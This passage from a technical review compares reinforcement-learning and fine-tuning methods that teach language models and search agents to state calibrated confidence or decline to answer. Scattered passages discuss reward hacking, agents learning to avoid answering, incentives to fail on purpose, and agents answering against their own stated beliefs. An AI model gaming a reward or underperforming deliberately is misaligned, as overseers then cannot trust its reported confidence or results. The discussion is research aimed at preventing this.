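Fine-tuning on answers and confidence alone had almost no benefit on average. On the three-passage test, it lowered ECE in the two ordinary instruction-following models but raised it in the two that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Liu and colleagues conclude that NOVA's gains come from reasoning about noise. That is likely, but their comparison removes all reasoning from the training examples, which could by itself harm models built to reason before answering. Training on examples with ordinary reasoning,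 selected in the same way, would have been a fairer test.

Moving from three passages to five tests whether the models had merely learned a fixed layout. NOVA still reduced ECE by 8 points. But this test used only Natural Questions and Bamboogle, where the untrained models' ECE was lower with five passages (0.28) than with three (0.38). The longer input was therefore unfamiliar, but it did not make calibration harder.

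The results with real retrievers are more persuasive because the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Gemini. With Contriever, ECE fell by 19 points, or 39% of its original value. Llama-3.1 improved most, with its ECE falling from 0.47 to 0.19 and its AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.81. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.29, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.68, so a simple correction of its confidence figures might have achieved as much.

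On the three-passage test, NOVA raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points for three models and lowered it by about 5 for Llama-3.1, the model whose calibration improved most. The average ECE of 0.30 is still high, although it isn't directly comparable with RLCR's 0.08 because the models, questions and marking rules differ.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which of the three rules produced the improvement. They sorted the test questions by the kind of evidence supplied and swapped in NOVA's responses for one kind at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.33 when they swapped the responses to conflicting passages, to 0.35 for a single useful passage, and to 0.30 for passages that did not help. These results show how much the gains on each kind of evidence reduced ECE, but they don't separate the effects of the rules, because every swapped response came from a model trained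 on all three. Testing one rule would require training a model without it.

### When the newer passage is right

The rule for contradictory passages is the most questionable of the three. It works well in Liu and colleagues' own example, a question about which planet Maggie's alien father comes from in a *Simpsons* episode. One passage has the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two invented ones have Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before NOVA training, the Llama model chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict, applied the rule and lowered its confidence to 10%.

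Suppose a shop has extended its returns period from 30 days to 60, and a customer asks how long they have to return a coat. The system retrieves both versions of the policy, each with its date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a similar change to show that a retriever can score two versions of a policy as almost equally relevant. The model learned the 30-day figure in training. Under NOVA's rule, it should ignore the passages because they contradict each other, and answer "30 days" from memory, as confidently as it would without them. That confidence could be very high if the old policy was widely published.

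The answer is wrong, although the input contains the right one with a date showing that it is more recent. The old passage may even seem to confirm the model's memory, because both contain the same outdated policy.

The effect on calibration can be large. Suppose a model's memory is right 80% of the time about facts that have not changed, and 40% of conflicts arise because a fact has changed. Its answers from memory will be right in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of conflicts. If it still states 80% confidence, it is overconfident by 32 points. If it learns to state 48%, it is calibrated but keeps giving outdated answers. With calibrated confidence, answering from memory would earn an average RLCR reward of 0.48² = 0.23, while following the latest dated passage would earn 0.9² = 0.81 if that passage were right 90% of the time.

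Relying on memory is risky even when the model has seen the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer even though the right prompt could draw out the current one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. But *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that models also struggled when given outdated and conflicting passages, and could do worse with them than with no documents.

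Liu and colleagues accept that the model's memory may be out of date and that one of the contradictory passages may be right. They defend the rule as a cautious choice when the model can't tell which source to believe. The policy example is not such a case, and NOVA's training data would not teach the model to recognise this. Gemini wrote the contradictory passages to support wrong answers, so no example shows a new passage correctly replacing an old one.

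A better rule would be for the model to look for a reason to prefer one passage before disregarding them all. The reason might be a later date, a version number, a more authoritative source, or a sign that the passages describe different people, as with Judge Day. If it finds none, the model can treat its memory as one more piece of evidence, and its confidence should fall. Better document handling can also remove some conflicts before the passages reach the model. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of a set of version-related questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

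A developer can test for this fault with a few dozen questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. The model should answer each question three times, once given only the old passage, once given only the new passage, and once given both. If it gives the new answer when given only the new passage but the old answer when given both, the fallback rule is making the model less accurate.

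### Choosing between RLCR and NOVA

RLCR needs many questions with reliable reference answers. To copy Damani and colleagues' design, a developer must also know which paragraphs are needed to answer each question, so as to remove them. NOVA needs fewer questions, but each passage must be correctly labelled as useful, contradictory or irrelevant, and someone has to write the contradictory passages. NOVA is more realistic for a company with 2,000 carefully labelled questions, while RLCR better suits a company with 20,000 past questions and checked answers but no document labels.

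Damani and colleagues' method requires substantially more computation than NOVA, but the difference isn't prohibitive for small models. One pass through their training set requires 640,000 sampled responses, which can't all be generated in advance because the model's weights change during training. NOVA samples 96,000 responses per model once, then trains on fewer than 2,000. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning in a set-up similar to RLCR's, and each run finished within 24 hours on Nvidia A100 or H100 cards.

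When both methods are practical, the choice should depend on the goal. RLCR is better for a model that can still become much more accurate at the task, because it rewards correct answers directly. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by 22 points and also improved calibration. NOVA suits a model that is already about as accurate as it can get but relies too heavily on bad passages. A model trained with NOVA also writes a judgement of each passage, which users can check.

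The evidence that NOVA works with real retrieval is stronger than the evidence for RLCR, because NOVA's gains held up with two retrievers it had not trained on. A developer who chooses RLCR should therefore train on passages from the system's own retriever, including its failures, and reserve documents from a different source for testing. If the documents change over time, both methods need training examples in which the newest passage is right.

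Training could also combine the two, using NOVA's examples as a warm-up before RLCR. Wang and colleagues' results with a similar sequence make this promising, but the warm-up should leave out the rule about contradictory passages and any example with a wrong answer to a question the model could have answered correctly.

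## Training search agents to state calibrated confidence

A search agent gathers its own evidence, unlike a model that reads fixed documents, so two runs on the same question can end with different pages. On the Judge Day question, one run might search for "Judge Day birthplace", find the Alabama judge and stop. Another might add the name of the court to the query and find the judge from Ohio.

Most training methods still give each run a single reward at the end. That reward is the only signal for improving the queries, the decision to stop, the reading of the pages, the answer and the stated confidence, and GRPO applies it equally to everything the model wrote. If a run finds the Ohio judge's page but misreads it and answers "Alabama", training discourages the good query along with the bad answer. Training also reinforces a useless search if the model then guesses "Ohio" correctly. Good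 queries lead to right answers more often than bad ones do, so these errors tend to cancel out over many runs, but the agent needs more runs to learn the same thing.

Confidence is also harder to learn because the right level depends on what the agent found in each run. The same answer may deserve more than 60% confidence if the agent found the court's name, and less if it didn't. The right level also changes during training as the agent gets better at searching.

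### The Calibration Agentic RL recipe

After their pilot study of overconfidence with tools, Xuan and colleagues developed a training method that they call Calibration Agentic RL (CAR). It adds a confidence figure and a new reward to an existing way of training search agents:

1. Start from Search-R1, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. Its reward checks whether the final answer exactly matches the reference and whether the run kept to the required order of steps.
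2. Give the model a local search engine. This one searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with E5, a neural retriever.
3. Draw the training questions from a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA.
4. Instruct the model to write a confidence from 0 to 100 between tags.
5. Score the answer and its confidence together, and subtract a fixed penalty if the run breaks the format or leaves out the confidence tag. If the program cannot read a number, it substitutes a default, so that the agent still gets credit for a right answer.
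6. Update the model with GRPO.

The penalty in step 5 must be larger than any gain the agent could get by leaving out its confidence. Under RLCR, that gain can be as much as one point if a missing confidence is treated as 0%.

Xuan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They chose instruction-tuned versions because these give a confidence figure more reliably. With each model, they compared four rewards: an accuracy-only reward, RLCR, a variant of RLCR that gives its squared-error reward a weight of 1/3, and a reward of their own design.

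### What the margin-separated reward changes

Their own design is the margin-separated calibration reward. With $y$ for the outcome, $q$ for the stated confidence and two positive coefficients, it is

$$R=y\bigl[1+b_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\bigr]-(1-y)\,b_2\,q^2$$

The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Under RLCR, by contrast, both earn 0 at 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues argue that this overlap makes training sensitive to question difficulty and leaves the agent a "safe failure", which the margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers is meant to remove.

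If the two coefficients are equal, the reward turns out to be a familiar one. Writing $b$ for both,

$$R=(1+b)\,y-b\,(q-y)^2=(1+b)\left[\,y-\frac{b}{1+b}\,(q-y)^2\right]$$

The bracket contains the weighted squared-error reward with $k=b/(1+b)$, which is always below the safe limit of 1. With $b=0.5$, the weight is 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues tested as a separate alternative, and with $b=1$ it is 1/2. The factor in front has no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's spread cancels it. Without that division, it acts like a larger step size. It also makes the format penalty smaller relative to the rest of the reward.

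The weighted squared error also guarantees a margin between right and wrong answers whenever the weight $k$ is below 1, because a right answer earns at least $1-k$ and a wrong one at most 0.

Unequal coefficients do give a different reward, but one that no longer favours honest confidence. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial q}=2p\,b_1(1-q)-2(1-p)\,b_2\,q$$

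which is zero at

$$q^*=\frac{p\,b_1}{p\,b_1+(1-p)\,b_2}$$

With $b_1=1$ and $b_2=2$, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 43%. With the coefficients swapped, it is 75%. This agrees with the general condition for honest confidence that Tan and colleagues prove, which this reward meets only if $b_1=b_2$. The damage is limited because the distortion multiplies the odds by $b_1/b_2$, which preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. A developer who knew the ratio could undo the distortion afterwards, but setting the coefficients equal is simpler.

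Xuan and colleagues call the reward novel, but their definition requires only that both coefficients be positive, so whether it is new depends on the values they used in training. If the coefficients were equal, the method is the squared-error reward with a smaller weight, and its results are evidence about the weight. If they were unequal, the formula is new but has a built-in miscalibration. The training configuration is therefore worth checking before reusing the code or citing the results. The idea of the gap is a contribution either way, and Tan and colleagues credit them with it in their account of which rewards are safe.

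A smaller weight also has a cost for search agents in particular. The expected reward for an honest attempt, leaving out the factor in front, is

$$V(p)=(1-k)\,p+k\,p^2$$

Only the second term gives an agent a reason to check an answer it would give anyway. In the earlier example, where an agent is 60% sure and considers one more search, the search adds 0.09 to its expected reward under RLCR, but only 0.045 with a weight of 1/2 and 0.03 with a weight of 1/3. The margin encourages the agent to attempt difficult questions, but gives it less reason to verify its answers.

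### Results with Wikipedia search

Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC. SimpleQA-verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions not used in training. The agents searched the 2018 Wikipedia throughout.

| Model and reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy-only | 43.1%, 0.528, 0.600 | 27.4%, 0.699, 0.599 | 34.8%, 0.610, 0.702 |
| RLCR | 22.3%, 0.091, 0.941 | 24.3%, 0.148, 0.902 | 21.2%, 0.027, 0.983 |
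| Weight of 1/3 | 44.5%, 0.307, 0.677 | 28.5%, 0.329, 0.651 | 35.8%, 0.203, 0.740 |
| Margin | 45.5%, 0.303, 0.699 | 29.2%, 0.286, 0.688 | 36.6%, 0.192, 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy-only | 61.1%, 0.363, 0.563 | 54.8%, 0.424, 0.551 | 40.7%, 0.441, 0.776 |
| RLCR | 65.2%, 0.221, 0.693 | 48.7%, 0.330, 0.583 | 24.4%, 0.050, 0.940 |
| Weight of 1/3 | 67.7%, 0.281, 0.629 | 52.8%, 0.368, 0.600 | 40.5%, 0.177, 0.798 |
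| Margin | 69.3%, 0.238, 0.637 | 56.8%, 0.326, 0.641 | 40.9%, 0.150, 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy-only | 45.7%, 0.452, 0.634 | 46.6%, 0.408, 0.671 | 42.2%, 0.287, 0.874 |
| RLCR | 28.5%, 0.115, 0.918 | 36.6%, 0.184, 0.856 | 33.1%, 0.036, 0.973 |
| Weight of 1/3 | 44.2%, 0.274, 0.718 | 45.0%, 0.281, 0.727 | 40.1%, 0.127, 0.912 |
| Margin | 45.5%, 0.272, 0.724 | 45.9%, 0.269, 0.740 | 41.8%, 0.106, 0.929 |

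The margin reward improved ECE and AUROC in all nine comparisons with accuracy-only training, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. ECE fell by 23% to 69% in relative terms. Softening the accuracy-only agents' confidence with a fixed formula lowered ECE by only 3 to 7 points and could not change AUROC, so training did more than rescale their confidence. Xuan and colleagues also tried MASH, which penalises excessive searching, but it had little effect on ECE for the two Qwen2.5 models and raised it for Qwen3-4B.

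These agents are still badly overconfident, even on new questions from the two datasets they trained on. Their ECE of 0.303, with 45.5% accuracy, is far above the 0.03 that RLCR achieved with all the evidence supplied, even allowing for the different model and questions.

The margin also beat the weight of 1/3 on accuracy, ECE and AUROC in every column, by 0.4 to 4 points of accuracy. The nine comparisons come from only three pairs of trained agents, so they are weaker support for the new formula than nine separate pairs would give. With equal coefficients, the two rewards differ only in their weight and scale, so the gap could reflect a better weight or ordinary variation between runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help show which.

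### When ECE equals the Brier score

For several of these agents, ECE and the Brier score are almost identical. The 3B agent trained with RLCR has an ECE of 0.091, 0.148 and 0.027 on the three sets, and its Brier scores are the same to three decimals. With the margin, the same model has an ECE of 0.303, 0.286 and 0.192 and Brier scores of 0.303, 0.289 and 0.191.

The two measures have to agree if every confidence is 0% or 100%. The squared error is then 1 when the confidence contradicts the outcome and 0 otherwise, so the Brier score is the share of answers with a contradiction. ECE has only two occupied bins. The gap in the top one is the share of its answers that are wrong, and the gap in the bottom one is the share that are right. Weighting each gap by the size of its bin gives

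$$\text{ECE}=\frac{\text{wrong answers at 100\%}+\text{right answers at 0\%}}{N}=\text{Brier}$$

Equality does not prove that the confidences are binary. A model that always states 80% and is right 40% of the time gets 0.40 on both measures. AUROC offers a second check. If every right answer has 100% confidence, and some of the wrong ones do too, then

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{\text{ECE}}{2(1-\text{accuracy})}$$

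For the 3B agent with RLCR, this formula predicts 0.941, 0.902 and 0.983, which are exactly the published values.

So we can reconstruct this agent's results on Natural Questions. It stated about 100% confidence on 31% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. On the other 69%, it stated about 0% confidence and was almost never right. Its ECE was an excellent 0.091 even though it was overconfident by 29 points on the answers it presented as certain. It also answered only 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the accuracy-only agent.

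The margin-trained agents fit the pattern less closely. For the 3B agent on Natural Questions, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.722, and the actual value is 0.699. The 7B agent's ECE and Brier score are further apart, at 0.238 and 0.255, so it probably states more values between 0% and 100%. When an agent mostly states 0% or 100%, a user who acts only on answers with confidence above 80% gets the same answers as one who sets the threshold at 30%.

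A developer can check for this quickly by plotting how often the model states each confidence level. If nearly all answers fall at the two ends of the scale, the likely causes are a starting model that rarely used other levels and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, which pushes confidence towards the extremes. Xuan and colleagues cite the standard form of GRPO, which includes that division.

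### Why RLCR lost accuracy here and kept it with fixed documents

Xuan and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss of accuracy to reward hacking. But in theory RLCR's reward is safe from this, because an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than giving up. Their own results also suggest a different explanation. The average RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, and on this measure the agent trained with the margin beats the one trained with RLCR in seven of the nine comparisons. Both exceptions involve the 3B model. On Natural Questions, the 3B agent scores 0.13 when trained with RLCR and 0.15 when trained with the margin. On SimpleQA-verified, the 7B agent scores 0.19 with RLCR and 0.25 with the margin.

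An agent that exploits a reward should score well on it. These agents mostly scored worse on their own training reward than agents trained on something else, so they seem to have got stuck before reaching a better policy.

Overconfidence at the start of training could have this effect, because an agent that always states 90% may give up on hard questions before it learns to lower its confidence. This probably applied to the untrained 3B model, which was very confident but answered at most about a third of the questions correctly when prompted to search. Under RLCR, attempts at a stated 90% lose reward on average when the chance of success is below 45%, but a weight of 1/3 lowers that threshold to 21%. The 7B results fit this account. RLCR raised accuracy by 4 points on Natural Questions, where the accuracy-only agent was right 61% of the time, and cut it by 16 points on SimpleQA-verified,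 where that agent was right 41% of the time.

But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. When Tan and colleagues used RLCR to train the same 3B model with fixed HotpotQA passages, the model kept its accuracy even on the hardest questions, where it answered only about one in five correctly.

One difference between the two experiments is that only one requires the model to search. A model that starts giving up on fixed documents still has them in its input and can return to using them. A search agent that starts giving up may also stop searching properly, which lowers its chance of success and makes giving up an even better option by comparison.

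The other difference is that Tan and colleagues' algorithm did not divide by the spread of the group's rewards, and neither did the one Damani and colleagues used in the original RLCR experiments. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the spread can give the least confident run a large positive advantage, which for a search agent also reinforces that run's failed searches. With eight runs per question, all eight fail 17% of the time if each has a 20% chance of success, and 43% of the time if each has a 10% chance.

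Search training can be unstable even without a confidence reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent* (2026) compared three reinforcement learning algorithms for search agents and found GRPO the least stable. It also found that a reward for partial word overlap with the reference answer made training collapse, because the agents learned to avoid answering. Penalties on the agents' actions fixed this, and the overlap reward then did better than a reward for exact matches.

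The obvious experiment is to train a search agent with RLCR but without the division. If accuracy recovers, the margin mostly compensates for a flaw in the algorithm, and a developer can use the full weight of 1. Until someone runs this experiment, a weight between 1/3 and 1/2 without the division is the safer choice for a search agent.

### Live web search and code execution

Xuan and colleagues then replaced the search agents' old Wikipedia with a commercial web-search service, without training the agents further. They also applied the margin reward to a 3B model that solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Each cell below gives the result with the accuracy-only reward, then with the margin reward.

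| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live search, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2%, 76.2% | 0.213, 0.175 | 0.219, 0.175 | 0.659, 0.823 |
| Live search, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3%, 71.0% | 0.204, 0.176 | 0.204, 0.180 | 0.831, 0.790 |
| Live search, Qwen3-4B | 85.3%, 85.0% | 0.140, 0.034 | 0.140, 0.073 | 0.825, 0.765 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 18.2%, 20.8% | 0.692, 0.573 | 0.630, 0.485 | 0.489, 0.548 |
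| Code, AIME 2025 | 19.8%, 21.1% | 0.687, 0.519 | 0.632, 0.410 | 0.498, 0.695 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 77.0%, 76.9% | 0.151, 0.057 | 0.193, 0.168 | 0.622, 0.636 |

On live search, the margin lowered ECE and the Brier score for all three models, which supports the claim that calibration transfers. But AUROC rose for one model and fell for the other two. The accuracy-only versions of those two already ranked their answers well. Qwen3-4B probably did so through small differences near the top of the scale, since its average confidence was close to 100%. A correction fitted to a few hundred live results might have produced much of the same improvement, but Xuan and colleagues did not try one in this test.

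The benefit varies widely between models. The margin-trained 3B model had a Brier score of 0.175, but would have scored 0.181 by always stating its own overall accuracy. The corresponding scores were 0.180 and 0.206 for the 7B model, and 0.073 and 0.128 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's confidence is therefore useful despite the lower AUROC, while the 3B model's is barely better than a constant.

The 3B model's ECE and Brier score are equal again. If its confidence was still nearly always 0% or 100%, an AUROC of 0.823 implies that it gave 0% to about one in six of its right answers. It had trained with a search engine that often failed, so it may have learned to state lower confidence than its answers warrant with live search. A developer who changes the search engine should check for underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

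With the code interpreter, training improved every calibration measure and hardly changed accuracy, but the agent remained far too confident on AIME competition problems. On AIME 2024, it answered about 21% of problems correctly but stated an average confidence of roughly 78%. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning ability limits its calibration. That may explain the low AUROC, but not the high ECE, because a model can learn that it usually fails without being good at mathematics. Stating 21% confidence on every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for the trained agent.

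### Separate signals for searching and for confidence

A more direct remedy for the shared reward is to split each run and reward the parts separately, as DCPO does for mathematics. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, do this for search agents that work in teams. Their method, MASCAL, divides a run into a task segment, with the reasoning, searches and answer, and a confidence segment, in which the agent analyses how reliable its answer is. Each part gets its own signal:

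- The task segment earns 1 for a right answer in a valid format and 0 otherwise.
- The confidence segment earns $1-(y-q)^2$ if the format is valid.
- A log loss adjusts the confidence number directly.

The third signal is possible because the agent does not write its confidence as ordinary text. The program reads it from the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ that the model assigns to two designated tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

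$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

If log loss were the reward for a whole run, it would encourage the agent to fail on purpose. Here the answer is already fixed when the loss applies, so neither log loss nor squared error can favour a worse answer. There is also little need to decide how much confidence should count relative to correctness, although answering and stating confidence still share the same model weights.

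In MASCAL, the first agent passes its answer, evidence and confidence to a second, which decides whether to rely on them or search again. Fan and colleagues train the first agent and then freeze it, so that the second learns from reports with realistic mistakes. To find which words in the second agent's output depend on the confidence it received, they hide the number and measure how much each word's probability changes. They then give those words more weight in training.

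When two agents work in a chain, it appears to matter whether the first passes its confidence to the second. On three sets of questions that require several facts, a single agent trained with reinforcement learning for accuracy alone scored 50.5% on average, while a two-agent chain trained the same way scored 47.5%. Fan and colleagues report that MASCAL scored higher than both and improved the calibration of both agents. When they changed the confidence that the first agent passed on, the second agent's decisions changed.

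### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

An agent can also report that it is uncertain and answer anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this in three vision-language models that solved visual puzzles step by step. In one puzzle, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The models had instructions to wait until the evidence identified the answer. At turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list still named several answers, the untrained models committed to one of them 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and puzzle.

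An ordinary reward cannot correct this, because it pays for a lucky guess as much as for a well-supported answer. Sin and colleagues use the fact that the simulator knows the rules of the puzzle. Each observation in these puzzles simply rules some answers out. If $C$ is the set of answers that remain and $p_0$ gives each answer's probability before any evidence, the simulator can compute the exact probability of any answer $\theta$ in $C$:

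$$\Pr(\theta\mid\text{evidence})=\frac{p_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'\in C}p_0(\theta')}$$

A lookahead program then uses these probabilities to calculate whether the agent should continue or answer, and the reward depends on how the agent's action compares with the result. If the object could be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting another cup earns close to 0, while answering "cup 4" earns about −7, even if the object is there.

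After this training, the agents committed to an answer on only 0.1–2.2% of the turns where their own line still listed several answers. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model and test, by 17.1% on average, while training on final answers alone made the models worse on average. The share of episodes that ended in an answer with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74% on the three tests.

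The agents learned to act on what they already wrote, but they did not become better at judging the evidence. Given the same evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and the lines they wrote were not consistently more exact. A search agent might likewise state a calibrated confidence of 40% and still stop searching, so its developer should measure how often it answers at low confidence with searches left.

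The method does not carry over directly to web search, because no simulator can compute the exact probability of each answer there. The agents also did not state numerical probabilities. A developer could imitate the method in a closed collection of pages with known ambiguities. With the three Judge Days, for example, the training program could check whether the pages retrieved so far rule out two of them, and penalise an answer given before they do.

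### Larger models and longer tasks

CAR's largest model has 7 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings change with scale. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried an RLCR-style reward on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions without search, and it did not fix the model's overconfidence. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy on training questions varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.03. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so the method could still work at this size.

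On long tasks, a warning of failure is useful only if it comes early, before the agent has done most of the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7B agent to give a confidence at each step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the success rate measured at each step, which was 0.06. According to the paper, much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning that success was rare. But AUROC in the first steps also rose, by 0.05 to 0.10 across four versions of the reward, compared with 0.02 for a version that rewarded only the format. The agent had learned something about which attempts would fail, but not enough to improve the choice of which tasks to attempt.

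Long research reports are harder still, because they can't be marked right or wrong as a whole. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) presents a research agent that estimates and calibrates its confidence progressively. To apply RLCR's reward to a report, a developer would have to score each claim separately and then combine the scores. Adding the scores would reward padding the report with obvious facts at 100% confidence, and averaging them would reward leaving out any claim that was difficult to establish.

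## Training the model to decline when evidence is weak

A search agent could say that it doesn't know where Judge Day was born instead of answering "Ohio" with 60% confidence. Declining to answer, or abstention, is a coarser way to express confidence because it shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below some threshold. The user can't tell whether "I don't know" means 45% or 5%, and usually doesn't know the threshold either. But the user doesn't have to interpret a number, and withholding a wrong answer keeps it from misleading anyone.

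### A payoff rule that sets the threshold

An accuracy-only reward puts the threshold at zero, since any guess might earn something and a refusal never does. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2026 article, raise it by charging for errors. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the desired threshold. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

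$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so the model should answer above the threshold and decline below it. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. If an error is $L$ times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold should be $L/(1+L)$. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.

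An equivalent version gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each reward and dividing the result by $1-t$ gives the original version. Standard GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so both versions produce the same advantages.

Stating the rule in the prompt is not enough to make a model follow it. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% written into the prompt. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90%, where each error lost 3 or 9 points respectively, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score means that accuracy on the answered questions was below the threshold, so the models still did not decline often enough.

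One simple remedy requires no training. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. This improved every model's score at each of the three thresholds above zero.

### RLCR as an average over thresholds

Suppose a model states a confidence $q$, and a program plays the payoff game at every threshold $t$, giving the answer where $t$ is below $q$ and declining elsewhere. If the program averages the results with weight $2(1-t)$, each threshold below $q$ contributes $2(1-t)$ for a right answer and $-2t$ for a wrong one. As in the earlier calculation with users' thresholds, these amounts add up to the RLCR payoffs, $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$. The weights add up to 1, so RLCR is a weighted average of the games that Kalai and colleagues propose. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse of their result on weighted thresholds, which is that any non-negative weighting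 with finite payoffs for right answers gives a reward that is safe from gaming, at least in their weaker sense.

The weighting also keeps the penalty for an error bounded. The unweighted penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, but the weight shrinks at the same rate, so their product never exceeds 2.

Training at a single threshold keeps only one of these games, so it encourages a search only when the result might change whether the agent answers. In the earlier example, an agent is 60% sure of its answer, and another search would leave it either 90% or 30% sure. With a threshold of 50%, the search raises its expected reward from 0.2 to 0.4, because it can decline in the bad case. This gain of 0.2 compares with 0.09 under RLCR. But if the agent is 30% sure and the search would leave it at 45% or 15%, it would decline either way and gain nothing from searching, whereas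 RLCR would still give it a small reward for the better estimate.

### Fixed penalties and the questions left unanswered

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the simplest such reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose six of eight sampled responses are wrong and two decline. An accuracy-only reward would score all eight the same and provide no training signal. TruthRL's reward gives each response that declines an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58.

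*CalibraRL* starts from the same reward and makes two changes. It subtracts half the squared error between the outcome and the model's confidence, which it takes from the average probability of the generated tokens, not from a stated number. It also adjusts the reward for declining to the question. If the model's sampled answers to a question include $C$ right and $W$ wrong ones, the program estimates the model's accuracy $a$ on that question with a Beta distribution, whose parameters are $C+1$ and $W+1$. Declining then earns

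$$\Pr\!\left(a<\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12$$

With one right answer and three wrong ones, the probability is 0.81 and a refusal earns 0.31. With three right answers and one wrong one, a refusal earns −0.31. If every response is a refusal, each earns 0.

For an answer with an average token probability of 80%, the squared error alone raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 57%. Adding the reward for declining raises it to 71% when one of four answers is right and lowers it to 44% when three are. This adjustment favours the same choice as the fixed penalty already did, so it mainly makes the training signal clearer.

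The paper reports precision, meaning accuracy on answered questions, and truthfulness, the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines. A model that declined every question would score 100% on truthfulness. The paper also reports the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table shows the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, calculated from these measures, for LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages per question. R-Tuning is a supervised method that teaches the model to decline questions beyond its knowledge.

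| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| R-Tuning | 22.3% | 14.0% | 63.7% |
| *TruthRL* | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| *CalibraRL* | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Most of CalibraRL's 87.9% truthfulness therefore comes from refusals. It answers barely half as many questions correctly as the accuracy-only model, but makes only about a quarter as many errors. That trade-off is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct answer. CalibraRL is better than TruthRL only when the harm is at least as large as the benefit. At that level of harm, both beat R-Tuning.

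CalibraRL improves on TruthRL more clearly with the other base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, it gives more right answers (26.3% against 23.9%) and fewer wrong ones (18.5% against 23.4%), as it also does on TriviaQA. However, the gains from the two changes to the reward overlap. With Qwen, either change alone raised average precision from 60.3% to 64.5%, and both together raised it to 65.2%.

ECE also fell in all six combinations of model and question set, by 30.8% on average. On Natural Questions it fell from 0.32 to 0.19 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell least for LLaMA on TriviaQA, from 0.147 to 0.133.

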